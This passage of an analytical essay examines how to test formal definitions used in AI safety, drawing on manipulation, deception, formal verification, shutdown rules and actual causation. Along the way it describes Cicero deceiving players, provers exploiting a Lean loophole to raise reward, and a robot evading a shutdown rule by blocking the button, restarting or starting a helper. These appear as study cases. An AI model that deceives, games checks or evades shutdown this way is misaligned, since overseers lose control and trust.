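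Under a third criterion, manipulation requires an intention to trick someone into a faulty belief, desire or emotion. This covers a fraudster who uses AI to write messages from an imaginary relative in trouble. But it can miss manipulation that results when a website owner turns on automated A/B testing, which shows visitors different designs and then adopts the most successful one. The winning design may be manipulative even though the owner wanted only sales and nobody thinks the software has intentions in the ordinary sense.

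Suppose the winning page has a countdown that makes customers falsely believe an offer ends today. Under the behavioural definition of intention, the software intentionally causes the purchases, because it would have no reason to prefer that page if the sales were guaranteed anyway. It would also choose the page whether or not the offer was ending, so it doesn't count as believing the countdown. The causal definition therefore classifies the software as deceiving the customers, even though no one intended a false belief.

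But this works only while the test is running. In a structural causal game, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. Once the test ends and the design is fixed, the software stops adapting, so it is no longer an agent and can't deceive anyone, although customers still see the same countdown. The definition of deception also doesn't cover the subscription that is tedious to cancel, because those customers have no false belief.

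Klenk proposes defining manipulation as influence that aims to be effective but whose means aren't explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the person. This definition doesn't require an intention to trick, and Klenk also applies it to systems without intentions by asking what function their means of influence serve. By this definition, a recommender system that picks the next video to hold someone's attention is manipulative even if nobody at the company wanted to mislead viewers.

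This criterion may be too broad. Klenk gives dressing up for a job interview as an example of influence that is not rational persuasion, coercion, or manipulation. Yet an applicant who chooses a suit purely because it is effective seems to meet Klenk's criterion for manipulation. Klenk could reply that the suit shows the employer that the applicant takes the job seriously. But if that counts as revealing a reason, many manipulative influences might too.

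Similarly, a language model trained only to earn good ratings would seem to count as manipulative even when the best-rated answer is a plain and accurate explanation. That label might be a useful warning about how the model will behave when such explanations stop earning good ratings, but it is a poor test of whether the model is manipulating someone in a single conversation.

### A definition adopted for governing research

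*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, April 2026) proposes four levels of safeguards for research on deceptive AI, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. The safeguards apply only to research that meets the causal definition, so a project that the definition wrongly excluded would be exempt from all of them.

They have good reason to want a common definition, since an earlier review by Starace and others found that 39% of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception. The causal definition also covers deception by true statements. In an experiment by two of the three researchers, a deceptive game character misled other AI agents through misdirection rather than fabrication 95.8% of the time, so checking its statements for falsehoods would miss nearly all of the deception.

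The framework's eight case studies do little to test the definition. Starace and colleagues chose each case because it met the definition, so the studies can show only how the framework sorts deceptive systems into levels. None tests whether the definition excludes an honest error or a good teacher. The researchers also scored the cases themselves, and they acknowledge that evaluators who had not helped design the framework would provide stronger evidence.

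They also changed the definition slightly when they applied it to algorithms, adding to the third condition that the algorithm's behaviour "would differ if φ were actually true". This excludes two cases that the original condition covers. In the war game, $S$ would defend whether it was strong or weak, so the definition's standard example no longer counts as deception. A fraudulent chatbot that told every customer that their account had been hacked would not count either, because it would say the same to someone whose account really had been hacked.

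Starace and colleagues' treatment of intention is also unsettled. They say they assess intention at the level of design, by asking whether causing an outcome is the reason for an algorithm's structure. One of their cases is Cicero, Meta's AI for the negotiation game Diplomacy. Cicero planned attacks on players while sending them friendly messages, and a filter removed messages that would have revealed its plans. They classify Cicero as deceptive but also say its designers aimed for honest dialogue and did not anticipate the deception. The filter might justify the verdict, but another evaluator could apply the same rule and conclude that nobody designed Cicero to deceive.

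Independent evaluators could test the definition by applying it to cases such as constant signals, honest errors, bluffs and ordinary persuasion. Their disagreements would show which conditions need clearer wording before an ethics board uses the definition to decide which projects need safeguards.

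## Checking specifications in formal verification

Engineers who prove that chips and software work correctly had to deal with badly worded definitions long before AI safety researchers did. In their field, formal verification, *verifying* a system means proving that it satisfies its specification, the formal statement of what it should do. *Validating* the specification means checking that it captures what people need. A computer can check every step of a verification, but no proof can complete a validation, because validation compares a formula with an idea in someone's head.

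Suppose the controller of an office printer has the specification "every request is eventually granted". A controller that blocks all requests satisfies this specification and would pass verification, because there is never a request to grant. The rule "the agent shuts down whenever someone presses the button" has the same form, so an agent that prevents anyone from pressing the button would also pass.

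### Vacuity detection

Engineers often verify a system by *model checking*, in which a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach. The program either confirms the specification or returns a run that violates it. In temporal logic, a notation for what happens over time, the printer's rule is

$$AG(\text{req}\rightarrow AF\,\text{grant}).$$

$AG$ means "at every moment of every run", and $AF$ means "now or later, whichever way the run continues".

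Vacuity detection starts once the model checker has confirmed the formula:

1. Choose one part of the formula and replace it with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy.
2. Run the model checker on the new formula.
3. If the new formula also holds, the original passed vacuously, because the replaced part made no difference. If it fails, the run that violates it is a *witness*, an example of the original rule at work.

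Replacing "$AF$ grant" with "false" gives $AG(\text{req}\rightarrow\text{false})$, which holds only if nobody ever makes a request. The controller that blocks all requests satisfies this formula too, so the check exposes it. A normal controller violates it, and the witness is a run in which someone makes a request and gets it granted.

Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM introduced an efficient method for detecting vacuous passes in 1997, for a restricted class of formulas. In their experience, about 20% of specifications passed vacuously when engineers first verified a new hardware design, and every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or the model of its environment. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the method to richer formulas in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*. They argued that engineers should suspect an error even when model checking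 succeeds, because the model or the specification may be wrong. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi describe a vacuous property as one that engineers could strengthen without making it fail.

Later experience was less clear-cut than IBM's. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, reports that engineers don't consider every vacuous pass a problem, and that some definitions of vacuity take a long time to check. Suppose the printer gives each user a turn in rotation, whether or not they have asked. The rule still holds when "req" is replaced with "true", so it passes vacuously, but the users may be satisfied with how the printer works.

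The method also needs a system to check. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* points out that it isn't clear how to define vacuity for formulas without a system meant to satisfy them. This is a difficulty for AI safety because researchers often propose a definition before anyone has built an agent to apply it to, but they can still check the definition in a toy environment.

### Coverage, planted faults and small scopes

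While vacuity detection looks for parts of the formula that don't affect whether it holds, *coverage* analysis looks for such parts of the system. The tool flips the value of one signal in one state and checks the formula again. If the formula still holds, the specification doesn't constrain that signal in that state. For example, "every request is eventually granted" would still hold if the tool flipped the signal that identifies whose document the printer prints, because the specification is missing a requirement that people get their own documents.

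Coverage checks can also produce many irrelevant warnings. For example, they may flag that the rule doesn't constrain the colour of the printer's status light either, though this may not matter. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* notes that some methods require a specification to determine the exact behaviour of every signal, which gives up the advantage of describing a system abstractly.

*Mutation testing* replaces these single flips with faults that a person or program plants deliberately. Programmers use it to check whether their tests catch the faults, and it works for specifications too. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, tried it on IronFleet, whose verified software keeps several servers in agreement. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and applications generally expect the servers to carry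 it out only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that removes duplicates. The faulty version still passed verification, so the specification did not require that code.

They also built a tool that plants faults automatically by disabling random pieces of code. When they ran it on three relevant functions, it needed on average 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to produce a fault like theirs that passed verification. Someone still had to choose the functions and decide that the undetected fault mattered.

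Another practice is to search every case up to a fixed size. In Alloy, a specification language by Daniel Jackson, the user sets a *scope*, the largest number of objects of each kind. The tool checks every combination within that scope for a counterexample. This approach relies on the *small-scope hypothesis*, an assumption based on experience that most flawed claims have a small counterexample. The search misses any flaw that appears only with more objects than the scope allows. Nitpick, a tool for the proof assistant Isabelle, similarly looks for small finite cases in which a proposed theorem is false.

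A search needs something to compare the specification with. Engineers can ask a colleague who hasn't seen the formula to restate the requirement, then search for cases where the two versions disagree. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that people who didn't write a specification should write the tests for it. They tested IronFleet's specification by combining it with that of a simple counter. They proved that the combined specification allowed a single operation to take the counter to any value, which confirmed that IronFleet's specification didn't prevent repeated execution.

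### Two records of failure after proof

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers had proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm the other's identity. The handshake went 14 years without a known attack, until other researchers published the key reinstallation attack, or KRACK, in 2017.

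The phone installs the key when it receives the third message. If the router doesn't receive the fourth, it sends the third again, and the phone reinstalls the same key, which resets the packet counter. An attacker can cause this by blocking the fourth message. The encryption is secure only if no counter value repeats under the same key. When two packets use the same key and counter value, someone who knows the content of one may be able to work out the other.

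The attacker never learns the key and never impersonates anyone, so both proved properties still hold. The earlier models didn't specify when a device should install the key, and nobody had required it to install each key only once. Kosoy's analogy with cryptography leaves this kind of gap open. Another team later built a model that included nonce reuse, the repetition of counter values, and found no attacks on the keys between a device and its router in the patched protocol. The work took about 12 person-months, much of it spent understanding the Wi-Fi standard.

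Fonseca and colleagues looked for failures like this in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, tested it with simulated network and disk faults, and compared the systems with one another. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specifications | 2 | A check for a missing photo tested the text of the post instead, so it could never fail |
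| Verification tools | 3 | After the proving program crashed, the build tool accepted incorrect programs |
| Shim layer, the unverified code between the verified part and the operating system or network | 11 | A server expected to receive a whole request in one read and crashed when it got only part of one |
| Distributed protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. The bugs were in or around small connecting parts, typically a few hundred lines long, at the boundary between verified and unverified code. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs during more than eight months of work. For comparison, they found 12 protocol bugs in a year of reports on four unverified systems, but those systems were larger, had more users and did more. The study covers only three research prototypes, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, it suggests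 that verification worked well where it was applied, and that testers should concentrate on the assumptions around the verified part.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. A verified component can fail only if its code has a bug and the specification or the tools have a second bug that hides the first. Two careful programmers would produce such a match only by coincidence, but optimization pressure makes it likely when a machine searches for whatever the checker will accept.

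### AI provers and wrongly formalized statements

AI provers write proofs in languages such as Lean, whose *kernel*, a small trusted program, checks every step. The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether the statement expresses the intended problem.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found a vacuous statement in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. $N$ was supposed to be the smallest period of a repeating pattern, so the formal version required that no number below $N$ be a period. In Lean, 0 counted as a period, because any pattern matches itself after a shift of 0. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, so no case could satisfy them, as in the printer example, and a prover could derive the conclusion from the contradiction without doing any combinatorics.

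They also ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 statements including duplicates. The checkers produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a machine-checked certificate of a defect. Half of the 398 concerned statements that one benchmark's creators had declared as axioms, which a solver can cite as proof. The total also counts the same problem in different versions separately, so it isn't comparable to IBM's 20% rate of vacuous statements. Other warnings concerned Lean's arithmetic conventions. In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, and 2 divided by 0 is also 0, so a formula that looks right on paper can mean something else.

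Defects in a benchmark's formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 defective statements and tested two provers before and after. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were impossible to prove. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 of the corrected versions and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. On ProofNet, another benchmark, some statements were weaker than the intended problems, and correcting them lowered the provers' scores.

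Verification tools can also fail. A bug in older versions of Lean let one command report success without a complete proof, and at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any verification loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a general claim, but training does reward an incomplete proof that passes the check as much as a complete one.

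The best-known case is Problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system called Aristotle proved a formal version in 2025. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that this version was weaker than Erdős intended, and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection the statement came from, instead reports that the statement had an unintended extra assumption, but that Aristotle's proof didn't rely on it. The accounts may concern different defects, since a statement can contain an unnecessary assumption and also be too weak in another way.

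The collection contains 7,559 formal statements, and its maintainers have fixed 291 misformalizations. They classify 48% of these as misrepresentations of the source and 35% as semantic errors. The count includes only errors that people or programs have found. To find more, the maintainers regularly use the AI prover AlphaProof to try to prove and disprove the statements, and its successes mainly reveal misformalizations. An unexpectedly easy proof of an open problem in this collection is therefore a reason to check the formal statement before treating the problem as solved.

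The maintainers also require human review and encourage small test lemmas about each new definition. Such a test could have checked whether 0 counts as a period. Tests and basic lemmas make up 36.4% of the collection. Fixing a statement in advance also makes it harder for a prover's developers to choose a convenient version later. When OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, its Lean proof used the collection's existing statement with only technical changes.

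Independent review sometimes involves only a few people. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tests AI systems on 68 formal conjectures. Fifty come from the Formal Conjectures collection. The other 18 were generated automatically, and one of the paper's authors checked each against the original problem. Language models can help with this checking but can't yet do it alone. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems with known labels, it found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

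### Checking the shutdown rule

The same practices can test a safety definition. Suppose the warehouse robot has a shutdown button, and its formal safety definition is

$$AG(\text{press}\rightarrow AX\,\text{off}),$$

where $AX$ means "in the next minute, whichever way the run continues". "Press" means that the button registers a press, and "off" means that the motors have stopped. If "off" meant only that the software had accepted the command, a robot built on utility indifference could satisfy the rule with a broken wire.

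The vacuity check replaces "$AX$ off" with "false", which gives $AG\,\neg\text{press}$. This formula holds if the button never registers a press in any run. The model must allow a person to reach for the button in any minute, or the check would flag every robot, including the good ones.

Next, start with a robot that obeys the button and plant three faults:

| Planted fault | Does the rule reject it? | Does the vacuity check flag it? |
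| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot ignores the button while it carries a drum | yes | no, and it doesn't need to |
| The robot puts a cover over the button before it starts work | no | yes |
| The robot switches on a helper, which continues the work after the robot stops | no | no |

The vacuity check misses a slightly changed version of the second fault. If the robot covers the button only while it carries drums, which is when people are most likely to need the button, a press still registers in some runs. $AG\,\neg\text{press}$ is therefore false, and the check flags nothing.

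For the small-scope search, a colleague restates the requirement as "once someone has reached for the button, the motors stay off". In each minute, the person can leave the button alone, reach for it and press it, or reach for it and find it blocked. The motors are then either on or off in the following minute. One chance to reach for the button gives 3 × 2 = 6 histories, and each further chance multiplies the number by 6. The search lists the histories that satisfy the rule but violate the restatement.

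| Chances to reach for the button | Histories | Satisfy the rule | Also violate the restatement | Violate it without a blocked button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 36 | 25 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 216 | 125 | 79 | 7 |

With one chance, the search finds only the blocked button, but with two it finds a failure that nobody planted, in which the person presses the button, the robot stops for a minute, and then it starts again. The rule allows this because it only requires the motors to be off in the next minute. Coverage analysis would also have found the gap, since switching the motors back on two minutes after the press doesn't violate the rule.

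The histories don't record whether a helper is running, so this model can't represent the third planted fault, however many minutes the search covers. Planting the fault was useful because someone had to think of helpers and add them to the model.

The obvious repair is to adopt the colleague's restatement as the new rule. Someone else must then write a new restatement, because otherwise the search would compare the formula with itself and find nothing at any scope. The new rule also needs a check that someone can reach for the button, since a robot that locks the door to the button's room satisfies the rule vacuously. Extending the rule to everyone who *wants* to press the button would cover the locked door, but the robot could then talk people out of wanting to. Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition rules out harmful persuasion of this kind, but only by referring to what is really good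 for the person.

### When nobody agrees on the requirement

The search found a history that the rule allows and the restatement forbids, and a person has to decide which formula is wrong. If a technician had inspected the robot and switched it back on, most people would accept the restart, so the restatement is too strict. If the robot restarted itself, the rule is too weak. The model doesn't record who restarted the robot, so the search can't distinguish the two cases.

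A computer can run vacuity detection, coverage analysis and small-scope search on any exact formula and finite model, including formulas that define safety. These methods can show that a robot can satisfy a rule by covering a button, even if people disagree about what "safe" means. But people need a shared informal requirement to decide whether a result reveals a fault. In hardware, engineers can often get this requirement by asking the designer what a signal is for.

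Even technical terms can lack an agreed definition. IronFleet's developers didn't accept that their specification had a bug, because they didn't think linearizability, the standard guarantee for distributed systems, required carrying out each request only once. They added a comment to the code to explain this. The planted fault showed users that the proof didn't rule out repeated execution, but it didn't settle which definition of linearizability was right.

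Trying to formalize a requirement can also improve it. Several attempts to formalize Erdős Problem 978 showed that the informal question needed extra conditions, so its wording changed. This worked because the question had a written source and mathematicians could recognize which cases it was meant to exclude. But if two researchers independently formalized "the agent doesn't manipulate its user" and disagreed, comparing their formulas would not show whether one had made a mistake or they meant different things by manipulation. If they agreed, they might still have overlooked the same problem.

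Mutation testing is still useful here if people choose the faults carefully. People who can't agree on a general definition of manipulation may agree that a false countdown on a sales page is manipulative. Any definition that classifies it as acceptable then needs repair. They can also agree that some cases are acceptable, such as a plain and accurate answer to a question, and the definition should not classify these as manipulative. A contested case, such as an applicant who wears a suit purely because it works, can't serve as either kind of test until someone decides whether it is manipulative.

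## How much a survived search supports a definition

If a definition of manipulation classifies every agreed case correctly and a search for counterexamples finds none, its designers can be more confident in it. How much more depends on how likely the search was to find a flaw if there was one. Earlier searches give some idea of which flaws testers find and which they miss.

| Case | Kind of test | What broke | Where the flaw lay | Has a repair survived? |
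| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown button | Argument, small decision problems | An indifferent agent lets the wire to its motors fail | Definition | In part: causal indifference protects the wire but permits manipulation |
| Off-switch game | Small decision problems | A robot that is unsure what people want still ignores a shutdown order | Assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's knowledge | Only where the theorem's assumptions hold |
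| Side-effect penalties | Gridworlds, argument | The agent takes someone's sushi, or builds a helper that escapes the penalty | Definition, and gridworlds without helpers | For the sushi, but not for the helper |
| Reward tampering | Causal diagrams, simulated worlds | A detector misses an agent that tampers a little at a time | Detector, and environments with few ways to tamper | For tampering that affects all feedback equally |
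| Proxy objectives | Theorems, strong optimization | The true score falls while the proxy rises | Definition | Quantilizers, if the base distribution is safe enough |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Builder–breaker exchange | The reporter says what people would believe | Definition | None known under the worst-case rule |
| PreDCA | Argument, hand calculation | A contrived goal fits a clerk's decisions better than her real one | Definition | In part: the new agency measure met a new counterexample |
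| Deception | Argument, one-step games, human ratings | An honest estate agent counts as a deceiver | Definition | For single cases |
| Formal verification | Model checking, planted faults, audits | A printer that blocks all requests satisfies its rule | Specification, and unverified code around the proof | Often |

Most of these failures came from an assumption that didn't hold or a formula that didn't mean what people intended. Few came from invalid proofs. The off-switch theorem is still true, and so are the two security properties that researchers proved for the Wi-Fi handshake.

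Repairs have lasted best where people already agreed on the requirement. When a Lean statement allowed 0 as a period of a repeating pattern, mathematicians could easily see how to correct it. Repairs to definitions of shutdown and low impact have often created a new gap. For example, the fix that stopped an agent from putting the vase back on the belt also helped Armstrong's robot avoid the penalty.

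Most of the counterexamples are small, involving one wire, two programs or a single clerk. This is encouraging for exhaustive searches of small cases, though it may partly reflect how people search. A person can't easily think up a counterexample with forty interacting parts, so the literature would contain few of that size even if many definitions had them.

The tests also differ in which failures they can reveal. A thought experiment takes little effort and can cover any situation a person can describe, including one with an AI far more capable than present ones. A gridworld tests only the failures that its rules allow. Training an agent against a definition can reveal a trick nobody anticipated, such as spinning between two blocks and moving each one slightly, but the training may miss it.

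These cases don't show how common flawed definitions are, because researchers are more likely to write about a definition that failed in an instructive way.

### Detection power

*Detection power* is the probability that a search would find a flaw if the definition had one. Let $p$ be the probability that the definition is sound before the search, and $d$ the detection power. If the testers never reject a sound definition, Bayes' rule gives

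$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{clean search})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-d)}.$$

Suppose the probability $p$ that a definition is sound before the search is 0.2. Out of 100 definitions, 20 are sound and 80 are flawed. A search with a detection power of 0.9 exposes 72 of the flawed ones and leaves 28 definitions, of which 20 are sound. The probability that a surviving definition is sound is 20/28, or about 0.71.

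| Detection power | Flawed definitions that survive, out of 80 | Probability that a survivor is sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.96 |

Designers who are unsure of the detection power should use its probability-weighted average. If they give a 90% chance that it is 0.99 and a 10% chance that it is zero, the average is 0.891, and the probability that the definition is sound is 0.70 instead of 0.96.

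Repeating the search helps only if the searches are independent. Two independent searches, each with a detection power of 0.9, are as good as one with 0.99. But suppose that 20 of 100 definitions are sound, and that 40 of the 80 flawed ones have flaws that nobody in the field would think of. Those 40 survive however many people look, so the probability that a surviving definition is sound can't rise above 20/60, or 0.33.

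Researchers usually don't know the detection power of their searches, because measuring it requires definitions with known flaws. It is likely to be low, partly because often only a few people look. Soto, a handful of other readers and Kosoy herself supplied most of the counterexamples to PreDCA described above. The people who look also tend to have read the same papers and learned the same examples, so they are likely to overlook the same things.

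Human testers may be less capable than the system the definition is meant for. The hardest cases in the ELK exchange involve tampering that no human understands, so a human tester can describe it only in outline.

Patching lowers detection power further. Once designers have changed a definition to fit ten known cases, checking it against those cases has no detection power, because it would pass whether or not it was sound. Testing the definition requires cases that played no part in its design.

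### Three hundred clean tests

Random testing seems to avoid the limits of human imagination. If a definition misclassified 1% of cases, it would get 300 random cases all right with probability $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. So after 300 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, $n$ tests without a failure bound the rate at about $3/n$ at the same confidence level, so a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million tests.

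The bound applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the tests, whereas an optimizer selects cases by their score. As the best-of-$n$ calculation showed, an agent that compares enough options will almost always choose a high-scoring exploit, even one far too rare for 300 tests to catch.

Programming contests give a rare measurement of how well random tests find flaws. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) collected 403 programs known to give wrong answers on some input. For each problem, a language model that hadn't seen the faulty program wrote a generator of random inputs, which ran for up to a minute. These inputs exposed 58 of the programs, a detection power of 14%. If a definition had a prior probability of 0.2 of being sound, surviving a test with that power would raise the probability only to about 0.23. Random tests would probably do better on ordinary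 mistakes, because Sinha and colleagues favoured programs whose flaws were hard to find.

They also found 21 programs deliberately written to fail only when a particular, unlikely number appeared in the input. These were probably bait, since the contests reward people for breaking other contestants' programs. A random test would almost never hit the number, but anyone who read the code could easily find it.

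### The search for a definition of actual causation

Few definitions have faced as many counterexamples as those of *actual causation*. This is the causal relation between particular events, such as a car's faulty brakes and last night's accident. The causal definition of deception depends on this relation because it requires the speaker to cause the listener's decision. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) lists other uses of actual causation, including legal responsibility, moral blame and grading harm.

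Under the simplest definition of causation, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. This fails when there is a backup cause. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Her throw, not Billy's, caused the breakage, even though his rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown hers.

In 2001 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causality that uses *structural equations*, which state how each variable depends on others. The definition lets the modeller apply the simple test in an imagined situation, such as one where Billy doesn't throw. Further conditions prevent Billy's throw from counting as a cause too. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes the cases that led to later versions, including the one it introduces. The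 table adds a later counterexample to the 2015 version.

| Version | Troublesome case | Unwanted verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, 2001 | Ann loads Bob's gun but Bob doesn't fire, and Carl shoots the prisoner | Ann's loading the gun caused the death |
| Updated, 2005 | A bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned | The antidote caused the drinker to survive |
| With normality, from 2008 | An engineer switches a train from one blocked track to another | Flipping the switch stopped the train from arriving |
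| Modified, 2015 | A gang leader and his obedient follower shoot someone at the same moment | The leader's act was a cause, but the follower's wasn't |

The third version came from Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*. He said the existing definition had a serious defect and repaired it with a theory of defaults, which treats some imagined situations as less normal than others. He also showed that a mathematical property claimed for the 2005 version didn't hold.

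The 2015 version is simpler. It lets the modeller freeze other variables, but only at the values they actually had. Let $E(x,w)$ be 1 if the effect happens when we set the suspected cause to $x$ and the frozen variables to $w$, and 0 if it doesn't. If $x^*$ and $w^*$ are the actual values, the definition requires

$$E(x^*,w^*)=1\quad\text{and}\quad E(x',w^*)=0$$

for some choice of frozen variables and some alternative value $x'$. The cause must also contain nothing superfluous. In the example, Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If we freeze that fact and suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw isn't, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whatever he does.

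The gang case comes from *Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour's review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name. The follower shoots if and only if the leader does, and either shot is enough to kill. If the leader had held back, nobody would have shot. If only the follower had held back, the leader's shot would still have killed the victim. The follower's shot therefore isn't even part of a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour call this verdict morally intolerable. The structure has only three variables, but as far as they could tell, nobody had discussed it before.

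The same equations describe a machine in which one stuck component forces another to stay on. Rosenberg and Glymour think the definition is right to pick out only the stuck component in this case, because replacing it would fix the machine. But a definition that depends only on the equations must give the same result in both cases.

A defender of the definition could add a variable that records whether the leader's shot hits. That hit and the follower's shot then form a cause together, so the follower is part of a cause. Halpern often adds variables like this, and there may be good reasons to prefer the richer model. But if people can choose the model after seeing the verdict, the definition becomes hard to refute, and its survival is weaker evidence that it is right.

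Rosenberg and Glymour also examine the normality conditions in Halpern's book, which proposes several accounts, each meant to handle a counterexample to the one before. One condition requires the imagined situation to be at least as normal as what happened. To show that Suzy's throw is a cause, we have to imagine that she doesn't throw and that Billy, whose aim is good, misses. If that situation is less normal than what happened, her throw no longer counts as a cause by itself, so the revised account fails on the same example that defeated the simple test. Halpern replies that the situation isn't so abnormal, but Rosenberg and Glymour think he says this only because his theory needs it.

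Clark Glymour and co-authors argued in *Actual causation: a stone soup essay* (2010) that a few examples can't cover the possible causal structures. One of their cases has five people voting between two options under a complicated rule. A rule gives an outcome for each of the $2^5=32$ voting patterns, so there are $2^{32}$ possible rules, or about 4.3 billion. Hundreds of thousands remain even if we ignore differences in how the voters and options are labeled, and the well-known stories about rocks and assassins cover almost none of them.

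Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, similarly argues against relying on examples alone, because there are "too many examples and even more intuitions". He returned to an idea that Pearl had started from, that a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. He combined six accounts of sufficiency with two of necessity to get twelve definitions, and proved that one of them is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 version. This equivalence supports Halpern's version without relying on intuitions about examples, although Beckers prefers another of the twelve.

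Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, built a definition entirely from the purpose of causal claims, which is to help people communicate and learn how a system works. It gives almost the same verdicts as an earlier definition of his. This agreement is some evidence for both definitions, but less than if two people had developed them independently.

According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), researchers are still proposing definitions of actual causation and finding counterexamples to them, and some now accept several notions of actual causation instead of looking for a single definition. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) extended the Halpern–Pearl definition to other kinds of model and to causes that involve beliefs or disjunctions. This makes the definition more widely useful and allows it to be tested on cases that earlier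 versions couldn't express.

Halpern wrote in 2015 that he knew of no way to argue convincingly that a definition is the right one, and that the best we can do is show that it is useful. The history of his own definition supports this caution. He and Pearl had tried it on many of the known examples before they published it, but Hopkins and Pearl still found a counterexample within two years.

### Keeping a definition despite a counterexample

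Weatherson (2003) argues in *What Good are Counterexamples?* that a good theory can sometimes outweigh an intuition about a case, so an apparent counterexample doesn't always prove that a theory is flawed. His main example is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose someone reads the correct time from a clot that, unknown to her, has stopped. Her belief is true and justified, but most people would say that she doesn't know the time. Philosophers usually take such cases, named after Edmund Gettier, to refute the theory.

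Weatherson points out that philosophers rarely abandon utilitarianism just because it gives an unwelcome verdict about a case, and that intuitions about logic and probability are often wrong. He would judge a theory by four criteria: how few intuitions it violates, whether its theoretical consequences are acceptable, whether its concepts are theoretically significant, and how simple it is. A theory that violated nearly all intuitions would be false, but one that violated a few might still be the best available. *Don't Believe the Hype* (2015) makes the related point that a counterexample shows only that either the theory or an auxiliary assumption is false. One such assumption is that intuitive judgments about hypothetical cases are a good way to find the truth.

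The calculation above can include mistaken rejections. Suppose testers find a counterexample to 90% of flawed definitions but also, wrongly, to 10% of sound ones. With a prior of 0.2, a definition with a reported counterexample is sound with probability 0.02/0.74, or about 3%. If the concept is so contested that testers wrongly reject 60% of sound definitions, the probability is 0.12/0.84, or about 14%, which is not far below the prior.

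Weatherson's argument seems right about contested cases. A researcher might reasonably count bluffing in poker as deception if this keeps the definition simple. The argument is much weaker for false passes that cause obvious harm, because it takes no subtle intuition to see that solvent on the floor is a spill. Weatherson also reports that many people consider a counterexample less damaging if it is obscure or fantastic. That may be sensible in the theory of knowledge, but a strong optimizer can turn an obscure exception into the most common outcome.

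Imre Lakatos, in *Proofs and Refutations*, shows how counterexamples can improve a definition. His example is Euler's claim that in any polyhedron, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside, it is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Someone could save the claim by declaring that a hollow cube isn't a polyhedron, a move Lakatos calls monster-barring. A better response is to find the step where the proof fails. The proof removes one face and flattens the rest of the surface, which is impossible here because the surface consists of two separate pieces. The theorem therefore needs the added condition that the surface can be flattened once a face is removed.

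Halpern's 2015 revision is somewhat like this. He asked why people blame Suzy, and answered that her rock actually hit the bottle. Requiring frozen variables to keep their actual values simplified the definition and also handled the loaded gun, the unneeded antidote and several other cases. A repair like this deserves more confidence than one that adds an exception for each case. But Halpern knew those cases when he wrote the definition, whereas the gang case was a new test.

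### Searches that count for more

Weatherson mentions Robert Cummins's objection that nobody can calibrate intuitions. People could check Galileo's telescope by pointing it at distant mountains on Earth and then walking over to look. Designers can calibrate testers in a similar way by planting known flaws in copies of a definition, as in mutation testing, and counting how many the testers find.

Testers need to find many planted flaws to support a strong claim about their detection power. If they find all 20 of 20, the 95% confidence lower bound on their detection power for such flaws is only 0.86. At 0.86, a search that finds no flaws raises a prior probability of 0.2 that the definition is sound to about 0.64. To support a detection power of 0.99, testers would have to find all of about 300 planted flaws. Even then, a real flaw may be harder to find than any the designers thought to plant.

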